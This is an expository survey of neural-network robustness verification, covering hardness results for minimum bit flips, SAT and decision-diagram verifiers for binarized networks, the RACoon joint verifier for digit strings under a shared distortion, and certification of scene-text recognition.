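Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) show in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that even a rough estimate of the number of flips can be infeasible to compute. Their proof uses the set-cover problem, in which the task is to choose as few sets as possible from a given collection so that together they contain every element.

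They turn each set-cover problem into a network. Each set gets one input bit, which is 1 if the set is chosen. Each of the n elements gets one hidden neuron, which computes

1 − max(0, 1 − number of chosen sets that contain the element).

This is 1 if at least one chosen set contains the element and 0 otherwise. The output neuron computes

max(0, sum of the hidden outputs − n + 1),

which is 1 only if every element is covered.

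Suppose there are four elements and three sets: A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {3, 4}. The original string is 000, so no set is chosen and the output is 0.

| Flipped bits | Hidden outputs for elements 1 to 4 | Network output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

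The radius of 000 is 2, which is also the size of the smallest cover. A greedy search, which always flips the bit that switches on the most hidden neurons, starts with a three-way tie. If it picks B, it must then flip both A and C, for a total of three flips.

Earlier work proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for set cover always comes within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the smallest cover, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. Flips correspond one-to-one to chosen sets, so the same limit applies to approximating the minimum number of flips in a network with n hidden neurons. The theorem describes what happens as n grows and does not give an exact limit for any one network size. For a sense of scale, ln n is about 9.2 when n is 10,000.

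The limit also applies to certified radii. If a fast verifier always returned a certified radius of at least one-fifth of the true radius, multiplying its answer by five would give an upper estimate at most five times the true radius. Weng and colleagues use this argument to show that good lower bounds are as hard to guarantee as good upper bounds.

The set-cover network is unusual in that changing a bit from 0 to 1 never switches a hidden neuron off. Without that property, the gap can be much wider. Take a formula with 100 variables that is false when they are all 0, and add 10,000 extra bits. Build a network that changes its label if the formula is true or if all the extra bits are 1. At the all-zeros input, the radius is at most 100 if some assignment makes the formula true and exactly 10,000 if none does. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of 99 would distinguish the two cases,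 which is NP-complete for formulas in general.

### Grey pixels, binarized weights and blocked images

The problem remains hard when inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. Weng and colleagues prove the same logarithmic limit when the distance is the total change over all inputs. They add a layer that counts a set as chosen only if its input has risen almost to 1, so an adversary gains nothing by spreading small changes over many inputs.

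*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) shows that the problem is also in coNP for ReLU networks when distance is measured by the total change or the largest single change. A damaging input might need too many digits to write down, so the short proof of failure lists which neurons are on and off instead. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming, a fast method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can check whether a damaging input exists. Wurm also shows that the robustness question is in P for networks in which every neuron is linear. The hard part is finding the right on-off pattern, since 300 hidden neurons can have up to 2^300 patterns.

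Restricting weights and activations to +1 and −1 does not help in the worst case. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input leads a binarized network to an undesired output. In June 2026, Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, classified three problems:

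- Deciding whether any string of +1s and −1s makes a two-class network output +1 is NP-complete.
- Deciding whether a rectangle of a given size can change an image's label is NP-complete if the adversary may put it anywhere and choose every pixel inside it separately.
- If all pixels in the rectangle must have the same shade, the problem is solvable in polynomial time.

None of these is about the minimum number of flips, but the first result implies that finding it is also hard. Since n flips are enough to reach every string of n bits, up to n flips can change a label of −1 exactly when some string gets +1. The flip problem is therefore NP-complete for binarized networks as well.

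The single-shade problem is easy because the adversary controls only one number, the shade c. For a given position of the rectangle, each first-layer neuron's weighted sum is a linear function of c, so each neuron switches at most once as c increases. In the paper's example, two neurons have sums 2c + 2 and 2c + 3, which change sign at −1 and −1.5. These values divide the possible shades into three ranges, each with a constant label. A network with N neurons in its first layer has at most N + 1 ranges per position, so a program can test them all.

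Goyal and Dutta test the switching values and one value below the lowest. That is enough if every neuron switches on as c increases. But a neuron that switches off as c increases keeps its old output at the switching value, so their test can miss the range just above it. Testing one extra shade inside each range fixes this and keeps the running time polynomial.

### Asking a SAT solver

A SAT solver is a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Its worst-case running time is exponential, but it can often rule out huge numbers of combinations of values at once. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) translates a binarized network exactly into such a formula, so anything the solver proves about the formula is also true of the network.

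The translation relies on the fact that a weight and an input, each +1 or −1, multiply to +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. A neuron therefore outputs 1 when enough of its inputs agree with its weights. With weights of +1, +1 and −1 and no bias, it outputs 1 when at least two of the statements A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0 are true, which is the same function as the three-input neuron of Shi and colleagues. A rule of the form "at least k of these statements are true" is called a cardinality constraint, and every neuron in a binarized network can be written as one.

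The requirement that at most k bits differ from the original string is also a cardinality constraint. Shi and colleagues describe how to find the radius by combining this constraint with the formula for the network and the requirement of a different label. Any solution the solver finds is a damaging string. If the solver proves that none exists, k is a certified radius. A binary search over k finds the exact radius of a 256-bit string in at most nine solver runs, though any run may take exponential time.

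Setting up the questions takes little computation. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) notes that building the formula takes only one pass through the weights, and that a verifier can store the formula and reuse it for other images. It also cites a finding that solvers take longer when the same network is expressed as an integer program, which is a set of linear inequalities over whole numbers.

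### Compiling the network into a decision diagram

A SAT solver starts a new search for each string. Knowledge compilation instead does most of the computation in advance, by converting the network into a form that makes radii easy to compute.

A binary decision diagram is a flowchart that asks for the value of one bit at a time and ends in an output of 0 or 1. Whenever two branches lead to identical remaining questions, the diagram merges them. The three-input neuron needs only four nodes:

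- The first node asks for A. Both answers lead to a question about B, but to different nodes.
- If A = 1, then B = 1 gives output 1 and B = 0 leads to the question about C.
- If A = 0, then B = 0 gives output 0 and B = 1 leads to the same question about C.
- C = 0 gives output 1 and C = 1 gives output 0.

To find the radius of a string, work backwards from the outputs and give each node a cost, the least number of flips needed to get from there to the other label. An output with the other label costs 0, and an output with the original label costs infinity, because it is a dead end for the adversary. At every other node,

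cost = the smaller of (cost after keeping the bit) and (1 + cost after flipping the bit).

For the string A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, which has label 1, the calculation is as follows.

| Node | Keep the bit | Flip the bit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | ∞ | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| B, after A = 1 | ∞ | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| B, after A = 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 1 + 1 | 2 |

The value at the first node is 2, which is the radius. The calculation visits each node once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the diagram. The diagram can be exponentially large, so this is consistent with the hardness results.

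#### How large the diagrams get

The diagram of a neuron with n inputs and arbitrary weights has at most 2^(n/2) nodes, up to a constant factor. Near the top, a level cannot have more nodes than there are ways to fill in the bits read so far. Near the bottom, the number of nodes is limited because the few remaining bits can add only a few different sums. The two limits are equal halfway down, after n/2 bits, which gives the exponent. For 256 inputs, 2^(n/2) is about 3.4 × 10^38, far too many nodes to store.

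If the weights and the threshold are whole numbers, the limit is O(nW) nodes, where W is the sum of their absolute values. The bits processed so far affect the result only through how much of the threshold remains, which can take at most about 2W values. A neuron with 256 weights of +1 or −1 and a threshold between −256 and 256 has W of at most 512, so nW is at most 131,072. *BDD4BNN* gives a smaller limit for cardinality constraints, O((n − k)k) nodes for "at least k of n".

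Multiplying decimal weights by a power of ten and dropping the remaining digits turns them into whole numbers. Each extra digit kept makes W about ten times larger. Shi and colleagues tried this on single neurons with 256 inputs, trained to tell the digit 0 from 1. Average accuracy was 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two, so rounding had little effect on accuracy. With five digits, the computer ran out of memory on all ten neurons they tried. The radii computed from such a diagram are exact for the rounded neuron, which may label some strings differently from the original.

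To compile a whole network, Shi and colleagues join the neurons' diagrams and convert the result into a sentential decision diagram, a related and more compact form. Combining two of these with s and t nodes can take time proportional to s × t, so the diagram may grow exponentially over a long chain of combinations. The diagrams for their trained networks stayed small, with 1,298 and 203 nodes for the two networks that distinguish 1s from 2s, and 5,900 for one that distinguishes 0s from 1s. The architecture probably helped, since each neuron in the first layer reads only nine pixels.

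#### From one radius to the average

A compiled network also makes it possible to count the strings needed to calculate a mean radius. Let S_1 be the set of strings with label 1. A string belongs to S_2 if it and all its single-flip neighbours are in S_1, to S_3 if it and all its neighbours are in S_2, and so on. S_k contains exactly the strings with label 1 and a radius of at least k. A string of radius 3 appears in three of these sets, so adding the sizes of all the sets gives the sum of the radii of the strings with label 1.

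In the three-input neuron, S_1 has four members, S_2 has only the string 110, and S_3 is empty, so the radii of the strings with label 1 add up to 5. The same calculation for label 0 gives 5, so the mean is again 10/8 = 1.25.

Shi and colleagues used this method for their 256-bit networks. Counting the members of a set takes linear time once its diagram exists, but building each new set requires combining many diagrams, which can take exponential time.

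*BDD4BNN* keeps its diagrams manageable by covering only the strings in a chosen region, such as those within a few flips of one image. It handles binarized networks with up to 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons. An earlier method, which learned the diagram by querying the network, was limited to about 64 inputs and five hidden neurons. *BDD4BNN* counts the misclassified strings in the region, and was 5 to 1,340 times faster than a method that estimates such counts with SAT solvers.

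### What this means for trained networks

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases in a growing family of networks, and it depends on the conjecture that P and NP are different. It does not show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. The proofs construct networks that encode logical formulas or set-cover problems, and training on pictures of digits need not produce anything similar. The trained network with the 203-node diagram, for example, turned out to be easy. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their results and call for an analysis of which features make a class of models hard in practice.

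Small examples do not show that trained networks are easy to verify exactly in general. Weng and colleagues report that Reluplex, an exact verifier for ReLU networks, can take a few hours to check a single example on a network with only five input neurons and 300 hidden neurons.

The theorem on approximation also does not rule out good estimates for most networks. The same paper introduces fast methods that compute certified lower bounds for real-valued inputs. On small networks where Reluplex could find the exact answer, the true minimum was only two to three times the certified bound, and the new methods were more than 10,000 times faster. Such results are not guaranteed for every network.

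A network can be easy to attack even when the exact number of flips is hard to compute. An adversary needs only some set of flips within the budget that changes the network's output, not the smallest such set. A greedy search may find one quickly even if proving that no smaller set exists would take years.

A designer can also make a network hard to check on purpose. A cryptographic hash function turns a string into a short code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a string that produces a given code. Since ReLU neurons can imitate any logical circuit, a network could hash its input and change its label only when the code matches a secret value. A verifier that works well on ordinary trained networks could miss that weakness, so its track record is weak evidence about a network from someone with a reason to hide one.

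## How many digits can be misread under one common distortion

Banerjee and Singh define the worst-case misread count for strings of binary digits that a network reads from a row of pictures. There are k images x_1, …, x_k, each showing a 0 or a 1. The adversary chooses one distortion δ, which is a list with one brightness change per pixel, and adds it to every image. No change may exceed ε in size. The count is the largest number of digits that the network can then misread:

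count = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of (the number of images i for which the network misreads x_i + δ).

The adversary mainly represents a faulty input device. For example, a sensor whose pixels each have a fixed error adds the same pattern to every picture it takes. Nobody knows the pattern in advance, so the definition covers every pattern up to size ε.

The same calculation applies to deliberate attacks. Banerjee and Singh cite work suggesting that, in practice, attackers can rarely tailor a distortion to each input. Instead, they look for a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that fools a network on many inputs. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images the network still reads correctly under the most damaging such pattern, so 85% accuracy on 20 images means that it misreads 3.

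### Why separate checks overstate the damage

Consider two images whose margins depend on one number d, the brightness change of a single pixel, which can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1:

margin of image 1 = 0.05 + d

margin of image 2 = 0.05 − d

Without distortion, both margins are 0.05 and the network reads both digits correctly. It misreads image 1 if the distortion d is −0.05 or lower, and image 2 if d is 0.05 or higher. A verifier that checks the images separately finds that each can be misread, which gives a count of 2. But d has the same value in both images, so the two errors cannot happen together and the true count is 1.

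A complete verifier would not fix this overcount. It would answer correctly for each image, but adding up those answers would still give too high a count.

The same distortion can naturally have opposite effects on the margins of 0s and 1s. The middle of a handwritten 0 is empty, while a 1 has a stroke there, so adding ink to the middle makes a 0 look more like a 1 but makes a 1 easier to recognise.

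For a network without hidden layers that tells 0s from 1s, we can calculate exactly how many digits one common distortion can cause it to misread. The network's score for 1 minus its score for 0 is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so adding the same distortion δ to every image shifts this difference by the same amount in each. An upward shift can only turn 0s into 1s, and a downward shift does the reverse. The maximum number of misread digits is therefore the number of vulnerable 0s or the number of vulnerable 1s, whichever is larger, where a digit is vulnerable if some allowed distortion would cause it to be misread when checked alone. If every digit is vulnerable, the maximum is 2 for the string 0110 and 4 for 0000.

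This rule does not hold for networks with hidden layers, because the same δ can shift the scores of different images by different amounts. Even then, a common distortion is much weaker than separate ones, because it leaves the difference between any two images unchanged. With separate distortions of up to 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an adversary could turn every image the same uniform grey, making a 0 indistinguishable from a 1.

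### Keeping the distortion the same in both images

To avoid the overcount, a verifier has to use the same d for both images while it searches for the worst case. Banerjee and Singh do this with a linear program. For the two images above, it is:

minimise t, subject to −0.1 ≤ d ≤ 0.1, 0.05 + d ≤ t and 0.05 − d ≤ t.

For any given d, the smallest allowed t is the larger of the two margins, so the program minimises the larger margin over all distortions. The solution is d = 0 and t = 0.05. Since this minimum is positive, at least one margin is positive under every distortion, and the network never misreads both images. Separate checks minimise each margin on its own and get −0.05 for both, so they cannot rule out a distortion that causes both images to be misread.

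The margin of a real network is not a linear function of the pixels. The verifier first computes a linear function that never exceeds it:

L_i · (x_i + δ) + b_i ≤ margin of image i, for every allowed δ,

where L_i has one coefficient per pixel and b_i is a constant. The linear program then uses these lower bounds in place of the margins. It loses nothing further: if the linear bounds imply that the images cannot all go wrong together, the program proves it.

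#### Weights instead of a search over distortions

Every linear program has a dual, a second problem that bounds the same optimum from the other side. The dual here gives each image a weight λ_i of at least 0, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the margins. This average can't exceed the largest margin, so if it is positive for every distortion, then under each distortion at least one image has a positive margin.

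With weights of one half, the average in the example is

½(0.05 + d) + ½(0.05 − d) = 0.05.

The distortion cancels out, leaving a lower bound of 0.05, the same as the solution of the linear program.

With many pixels, the adversary lowers the average most by changing each pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction. The lowest average therefore has a closed form, which a computer can evaluate without searching over distortions:

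G = Σ_i λ_i a_i − ε × Σ_j | Σ_i λ_i L_i[j] |.

Here a_i is the value of the linear bound for image i without distortion, and L_i[j] is the bound's coefficient for pixel j. In the example, both a_i are 0.05, the coefficients are 1 and −1, and ε is 0.1, so G = 0.05 − 0.1 × |λ_1 − λ_2|.

| Weight of image 1 | Weight of image 2 | Lower bound G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

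The first row is the check of image 1 alone. The bound improves as the weights become equal, because the opposite coefficients cancel inside the absolute value. If the adversary could distort each image separately, the coefficients would not cancel and G would be −0.05 for all weights.

Any choice of weights gives a valid lower bound, so a program can improve the weights by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that raises G, and stop before it reaches the optimum. Any proof it finds this way is still valid, though it may miss a proof that better weights would have given.

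### Why the bounds themselves need joint refinement

The example so far took the linear bounds as given, but a ReLU network has many valid bounds to choose from. Banerjee and Singh presented the verifier RACoon at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Its main new idea is to choose the bounds for several images together.

For any slope α between 0 and 1, the line αz never exceeds a ReLU's output max(0, z), so a verifier can use it as a lower bound. Suppose that the margin of image 1 is really

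−0.02 + max(0, d + 0.07),

which equals 0.05 + d unless d is below −0.07, where it stays at −0.02. The margin of image 2 is 0.05 − d, as before. Replacing the ReLU with its lower bound gives

margin of image 1 ≥ −0.02 + α(d + 0.07).

For image 1 alone, the best slope is 0, because the bound is then −0.02 for every d, which is the true minimum of the margin. With a slope of 1, the bound is 0.05 + d, which falls to −0.05.

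A slope of 0 is a bad choice for the pair because the resulting bound does not rule out an error on image 1 at any d, including d = 0.1, where the network does misread image 2. The linear program then returns −0.02 and cannot rule out that the network misreads both images at the same d. With a slope of 1, as in the original example, the program returns 0.05 and rules this out. Refining each image's bound separately can therefore discard information that the joint proof needs.

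RACoon avoids this by adjusting the slopes and weights together to raise G. Banerjee and Singh compared joint and separate refinement on one pair of randomly chosen images for each of four networks, two trained on MNIST and two on CIFAR10. With joint refinement, they proved in all four cases that no common distortion fools the network on both images. Separate refinement failed to prove this in any of the cases, even after the linear program combined its results. For one of the MNIST networks, the linear program raised the separately refined bound from −0.2 to −0.05, which was still too low. These four pairs show that the effect occurs in trained networks, but they are too few to show how often.

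### From small groups to the whole string

A positive G for a group of images shows only that the network reads at least one of them correctly. RACoon gets from such groups to a count for the whole string in four steps:

1. It checks each image alone with an existing verifier and discards those that are proved safe. A safe image never adds to the count, so this loses no precision.
2. From the remaining images, it picks the six that came closest to a proof, meaning those with the highest lower bounds on their margins.
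3. It refines the bounds jointly for every group of one to four of these six images.
4. It solves a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, to find the distortion that leaves the most images without a proof of correctness.

Users can change the limits of six images and four per group. These limits keep the third step short, with 56 groups instead of the 1,048,575 possible with 20 images. Each of the six images belongs to 26 groups and so gains up to 26 new linear bounds. RACoon also keeps the original bounds, so its result is never worse than that of a method using only those bounds.

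The mixed-integer program uses the same δ for all images. Each remaining image has a yes-or-no variable that records whether the linear bounds prove it is classified correctly at that δ, and the solver maximises the number of images without such a proof. In the two-image example with a slope of 1, setting d to −0.1 gives bounds of −0.05 and 0.15, so one image lacks a proof. No value of d leaves both without one, so the program returns 1.

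#### The number of integer variables

A mixed-integer program could also describe the network exactly, but it would need a binary variable for each ReLU in each image to record whether the neuron is on or off. For k images and n_r ReLU units, that makes O(k n_r) integer variables, or up to 60,000 with 20 images and 3,000 units. The time to solve such programs can grow exponentially with the number of integer variables, so Banerjee and Singh consider the exact approach practically infeasible even for small networks.

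RACoon replaces the network's internal computations with linear bounds and uses integer variables only to compare the output scores. It needs O(k n_l) integer variables for k images and n_l output classes, or about 200 for 20 images and ten classes. The linear bounds make the result less precise because they allow some combinations of scores that the network can never produce.

A network reads a digit correctly only if it scores the correct class above each of the nine others. A group of four images therefore has 9^4 = 6,561 combinations of rival classes, whereas a two-class network would have only one. RACoon refines the bounds for a single combination, using the rival that seems most likely to outscore the correct class in each image, and reuses the resulting slopes for the other combinations. The bounds remain valid but may be looser than they could be.

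### Results for strings of 20 digits

Banerjee and Singh tested six MNIST networks, each on ten randomly selected strings of 20 images. They compared three methods. The first checks each image on its own. The second, which they call the I/O formulation, computes the linear bounds for each image separately and then requires all images to share one distortion. The third, RACoon, also refines the bounds jointly.

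The table gives the average upper bound on the number of misread digits. The training methods prepare a network for distortion to different degrees. PGD trains on images that an attack has altered, IBP and DiffAI train for good provable bounds, and COLT combines the two.

| Network | Training | ε | Images alone | Inputs linked | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall | Standard | 0.10 | 19 | 18 | 16 |
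| ConvSmall | PGD | 0.12 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| ConvSmall | DiffAI | 0.15 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| IBPSmall | IBP | 0.14 | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| ConvSmall | COLT | 0.20 | 17 | 17 | 10 |
| IBPMedium | IBP | 0.30 | 12 | 11 | 3 |

RACoon gives the lowest bound for every network. The bound drops most for IBPMedium, from 12 to 3 at ε = 0.30. For the network with standard training, it drops only from 19 to 16, even though ε is much smaller. Without joint refinement of the bounds, requiring a shared distortion lowers the average by at most one digit.

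RACoon took 1.75 to 4.43 seconds per string, compared with 0.87 to 2.68 for the linked method and about 0.01 for checking images alone. RACoon can be faster than the linked method on longer strings because, unlike that method, it discards the safe images first. In a test with 50 images and the standard network at ε = 0.08, RACoon took about 4 seconds and the linked method took about 32.

#### Reading the bounds

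All the figures in the table are upper bounds, and Banerjee and Singh report no attacks that would show how close these bounds are to the actual worst case. Under the worst common distortion of size 0.10, the standard network might misread anywhere from 0 to 16 of 20 digits.

A low bound is still informative. Every distortion of size 0.10 is also allowed at ε = 0.30, so IBPMedium's average on the same strings would be at most 3 at ε = 0.10. The high bounds of 14 and 16 are much less informative. A classifier that ignores the images and always answers 0 misreads exactly ten digits of a string with ten 1s, whatever the distortion, which is a stronger guarantee than either bound.

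All 18 averages are whole numbers, which is very unlikely for averages over ten runs unless someone rounded them. If the reported averages for two methods differ by one digit, the actual difference could therefore be much smaller or nearly twice as large.

The result for IBPMedium does not fit the published settings. With those settings, RACoon improves the bounds of at most six images and leaves the rest with their bounds from the linked method. If a distortion leaves 11 images without a proof under the old bounds, at least five must still lack a proof after six images get better bounds. An average of 3 is therefore too low, even allowing for rounding. The experiment may have refined more images than the settings imply. That would not invalidate the bound, since RACoon's proofs hold for any choice of images and groups, but the mismatch makes the figure harder to reproduce.

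It is also unclear how many classes the networks had. The definition assumes a classifier with two outputs, but the experiments used existing MNIST networks from public collections, which normally have ten. Banerjee and Singh do not describe converting them to two. If the networks kept all ten outputs, reading a 0 as a 7 counts as one error, just like reading it as a 1.

### How much comes from linking the images

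The fall from 12 to 3 reflects two improvements. RACoon analyzes the images together, and it also refines the bounds for individual images, which the method that checks each image separately does not do. Banerjee and Singh separate the two effects only for worst-case accuracy under a universal perturbation, at smaller values of ε. The table below shows their percentages for three of the networks, converted to misread digits out of 20.

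| Method | Standard, ε = 0.08 | COLT, ε = 0.15 | IBPMedium, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images alone | 12.3 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Inputs linked | 10.4 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Images alone, refined bounds | 11.5 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Inputs linked, separately refined bounds | 9.9 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| RACoon | 9.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

For IBPMedium, refining each image's bounds separately accounts for 2.1 digits of the 2.6-digit improvement, and joint reasoning adds only 0.5. For the COLT network, separate refinement contributes 0.7 digits and joint reasoning another 2.6. Joint reasoning can therefore matter a great deal, but it may account for only a modest share of the most striking result, the fall from 12 to 3.

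Refining groups larger than pairs adds little to the proved accuracy. Banerjee and Singh varied RACoon's two settings, the number of images selected and the maximum group size, on four MNIST networks. With groups limited to single images and pairs, selecting seven images instead of two raised the PGD network's proved accuracy from 54.5% to 61.0%. Allowing groups of up to four raised it only to 62.0% and almost doubled the running time, from 4.3 to 8.4 seconds. In the other three networks, moving from pairs to groups of four added at most one percentage point. Most of the useful conflicts between images seem to show up in pairs.

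### Other strings and larger networks

Each bound applies to one set of 20 images, so a different string, or the same string in different handwriting, needs a new calculation. Banerjee and Singh use a theorem from earlier work to extend the accuracy results to new images from the same source, but small samples require a large correction. For IBPSmall at ε = 0.13, the proved accuracy is 89.0% on samples of 20 images, and the estimate for new images is 61.5%. With samples of 50, the estimate rises to 69.8%.

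RACoon is sound but incomplete. Branch and bound could make it complete by splitting the problem into cases, such as a particular ReLU being on or off, and computing tighter bounds in each case. Banerjee and Singh leave this to future work.

The networks in the misread-count experiments are small, with four or five layers and 60,000 to 400,000 parameters. Banerjee and Singh say that RACoon, like other verifiers that give deterministic guarantees, does not scale to networks trained on larger datasets such as ImageNet, which contains full-size photographs.

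### Faults that do not add a fixed pattern

The guarantee covers only distortions that add the same numbers to every image. Banerjee and Singh's mathematics also works with other limits on the size of δ, such as a cap on the total change instead of the largest one, but δ must still be the same for every image. This excludes many real faults, which apply the same rule to every image but change each one differently.

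Banerjee and Singh support their motive of a faulty device by citing Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, who study haze, contrast changes and blur. None of these adds a fixed pattern. Haze of density h and colour C turns a pixel x into

(1 − h)x + hC.

With mid-grey haze (C = 0.5) at a density of 0.4, a black pixel rises from 0 to 0.2 and a white one falls from 1 to 0.8. If a pixel is black in a picture of a 0 and white in a picture of a 1, the same haze brightens it in the first picture and darkens it in the second. The effect of the contrast change also depends on each pixel's brightness, and the effect of blur depends on the surrounding pixels.

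A fault that adds a fixed pattern can still fall outside the definition if the device limits brightness to a range. If the maximum is 1, adding 0.3 to a black pixel gives 0.3, but adding it to a white pixel changes nothing. The definition has no maximum, so under it the white pixel would reach 1.3.

A network's tolerance of small worst-case changes is also a poor predictor of its tolerance of haze. Paterson and colleagues measured both on pictures of speed-limit signs, using two small networks. For the six signs they list, worst-case changes of 0.002 to 0.010 per pixel were enough to cause an error, while haze had to reach a density of 0.225 to 0.830. The two measures can rank networks differently. On one sign, the first network tolerated less worst-case change than the second (0.002 against 0.006) but more haze (0.623 against 0.525).

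The joint method could probably handle haze with few changes. If the same haze affects every image, the images share a single unknown number, h, instead of a whole pattern δ. Each distorted pixel is a linear function of h, so the linear program would keep its form and have far fewer variables. Contrast and blur would be harder because their formulas are not linear in the strength of the distortion.

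## CAPTCHAs and other strings read from images

Suppose a proof shows that no allowed distortion makes a network misread more than three of 20 characters. The value of that proof depends on what the string is for. A website that uses a CAPTCHA rejects an answer with one wrong character, but a meter reading with a wrong last digit is still nearly right. If a serial number includes a suitable error-correcting code, software can repair all three errors.

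### One wrong character is enough

A CAPTCHA is a test that a website uses to tell people from automated programs. In the oldest kind, the visitor types the characters shown in a distorted picture. The website accepts only a fully correct string, so a neural network is guaranteed to pass only if it misreads no characters even in the worst case.

A verifier can prove that no picture will be misread by checking each one separately, because the count of misreadings is 0 exactly when the network reads every picture correctly under every allowed distortion. Banerjee and Singh's joint method helps only when some misreadings are possible and someone needs to know how many can happen together.

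A bound above 0 on the number of misread pictures still gives a weaker guarantee for shorter strings. Suppose that no allowed distortion makes the network misread more than three of 20 pictures. The network then reads at least 17 of them correctly, or 85%. Of the 38,760 ways to choose six of the 20 pictures, at least 12,376 include no misread picture, so the network reads at least 31.9% of the six-picture strings in full.

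Average accuracy is also higher per character than per string. If a network reads each character correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads a six-character string correctly with probability 0.99^6, or about 94%. At 80% accuracy per character, the probability is about 26%.

A distortion that affects all the characters at once breaks the assumption of independence. For example, if one scanner in a hundred makes every character unreadable and the other 99 work perfectly, accuracy is 99% both per character and per string. At the other extreme, six scanners in a hundred each spoil a different one of the six positions. Accuracy per character is still 99%, but only 94% of strings are right. Other patterns of dependence give results between these two. At 80% accuracy per character, the range is much wider, from 0% to 80% of strings.

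Dependence also matters for second attempts. A reader that fails on 6% of strings fails twice in a row only 0.36% of the time if its attempts are independent. But if the failures come from the 6% of scanners that always spoil one character, retrying on the same scanner never helps.

Confidence scores have a similar problem. Calibration adjusts them so that, for instance, answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. *On Calibration of Scene Text Recognition Models* reports that calibrating each character separately often makes the confidence for whole words less accurate, and recommends calibrating whole words directly.

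### When a few errors are tolerable

In a 20-digit binary number, the first digit is worth 524,288 and the last is worth 1. Misreading the last three digits changes the value by at most 7, while misreading the first three can change it by as much as 917,504 (524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072), out of a maximum value of 1,048,575. The change is that large only if the three digits are all 0s or all 1s. If they are 100 and the network reads 011, the errors partly cancel and the value falls by 131,072.

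In a network without hidden layers, a common distortion prevents this cancellation, because it can't turn 0s into 1s and 1s into 0s at the same time.

Banerjee and Singh say their verifier can also bound the gap between the true number and the recognised number. Their mixed-integer program would need little change. To bound how far the value can rise, it would add up the place values of the 0s that lack a proof, instead of counting them, and ignore the 1s. To bound how far the value can fall, it would do the reverse. A 1 without a proof can't be assumed to offset a misread 0, because the 1 may still be read correctly.

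An error-correcting code makes the position of the errors irrelevant. It allows only certain strings, chosen so that any two of them differ in many places. If they always differ in at least seven places, software can repair up to three misreadings by choosing the nearest valid string, because the misread string is at most three places from the original and at least four from any other valid string. In general, repairing t errors requires valid strings to differ in at least 2t + 1 places. If the software only detects errors, a distance of seven is enough for up to six misreadings.

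Making strings differ in more places requires extra length. The Golay code, a standard binary code, has 23-bit strings, any two of which differ in at least seven places, but only 12 of the 23 bits carry data. Fixing three data bits at 0 and leaving them out gives 20-bit strings that carry nine bits of data.

For such strings, an engineer needs to know the worst-case misread count. The code repairs any three errors, even if they depend on each other, so a proved bound of 3 guarantees that the software recovers the right string. An average bound of 3 over several strings, like the lowest one that Banerjee and Singh report, does not guarantee this for every string, because some may have a bound of 4 or more. The engineer would also need a proof for pictures of valid strings, not random ones.

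### Text without fixed positions

In all these examples, each picture holds one character. In a photograph of a sign or a page, software also has to find where each character begins and ends. If it misreads the "rn" in "barn" as an "m", it outputs "bam", which is one character shorter, so the Hamming distance between the two strings is undefined.

Losing a character at the start of a string and gaining a stray one at the end leaves its length unchanged but shifts everything in between by one place. A code designed for misread characters doesn't protect against such shifts.

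Researchers therefore often use the character error rate, which is the Levenshtein distance between the true text and the output, divided by the length of the true text. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Optical Character Recognition in Dynamic Video Environments* (2025) uses this kind of measure to evaluate vision-language models, which are networks that take both pictures and text as input. Its examples show why such a measure is necessary. On a sample of handwritten, partly hidden text, Claude and GPT-4 added text that was not there, while Gemini dropped a character.

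### Certifying text recognition

Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024) extended formal verification to networks that read text in natural scenes, such as street signs and number plates. They believe their method, STR-Cert, is the first to do so. It computes linear bounds layer by layer and tries to prove that the whole output text stays the same when every pixel may change by up to ε. Such a proof means that the misread count is 0 and that no character appears or disappears.

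They certified three kinds of network. Two of them share the same early stages, which straighten the text, extract visual features and pass these through an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step. They differ in how they produce the final text:

- The CTC decoder gives a label to each of many narrow frames across the image, then merges repeated labels and removes blanks.
- The attention decoder produces one character at a time, using the previous one as an input, until it produces an end marker.

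The third network, ViTSTR, is a Vision Transformer. It cuts the image into square patches and predicts all the characters in parallel.

For the attention decoder and ViTSTR, changing any label before the end marker changes the text, so the verifier has to prove that every such label is stable. With the CTC decoder, some label changes leave the text the same. If "–" stands for a blank, the frames "–cc–att–" give "cat". Changing the second "c" to a blank still gives "cat", but changing the "a" to a blank gives "ct".

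For each frame, the procedure for the CTC decoder lists every label that the verifier can't rule out. No frame has more than three harmless labels, so the procedure doesn't certify the text if any list is longer than that. Otherwise, it decodes every combination of the listed labels and certifies the text only if they all give the original.

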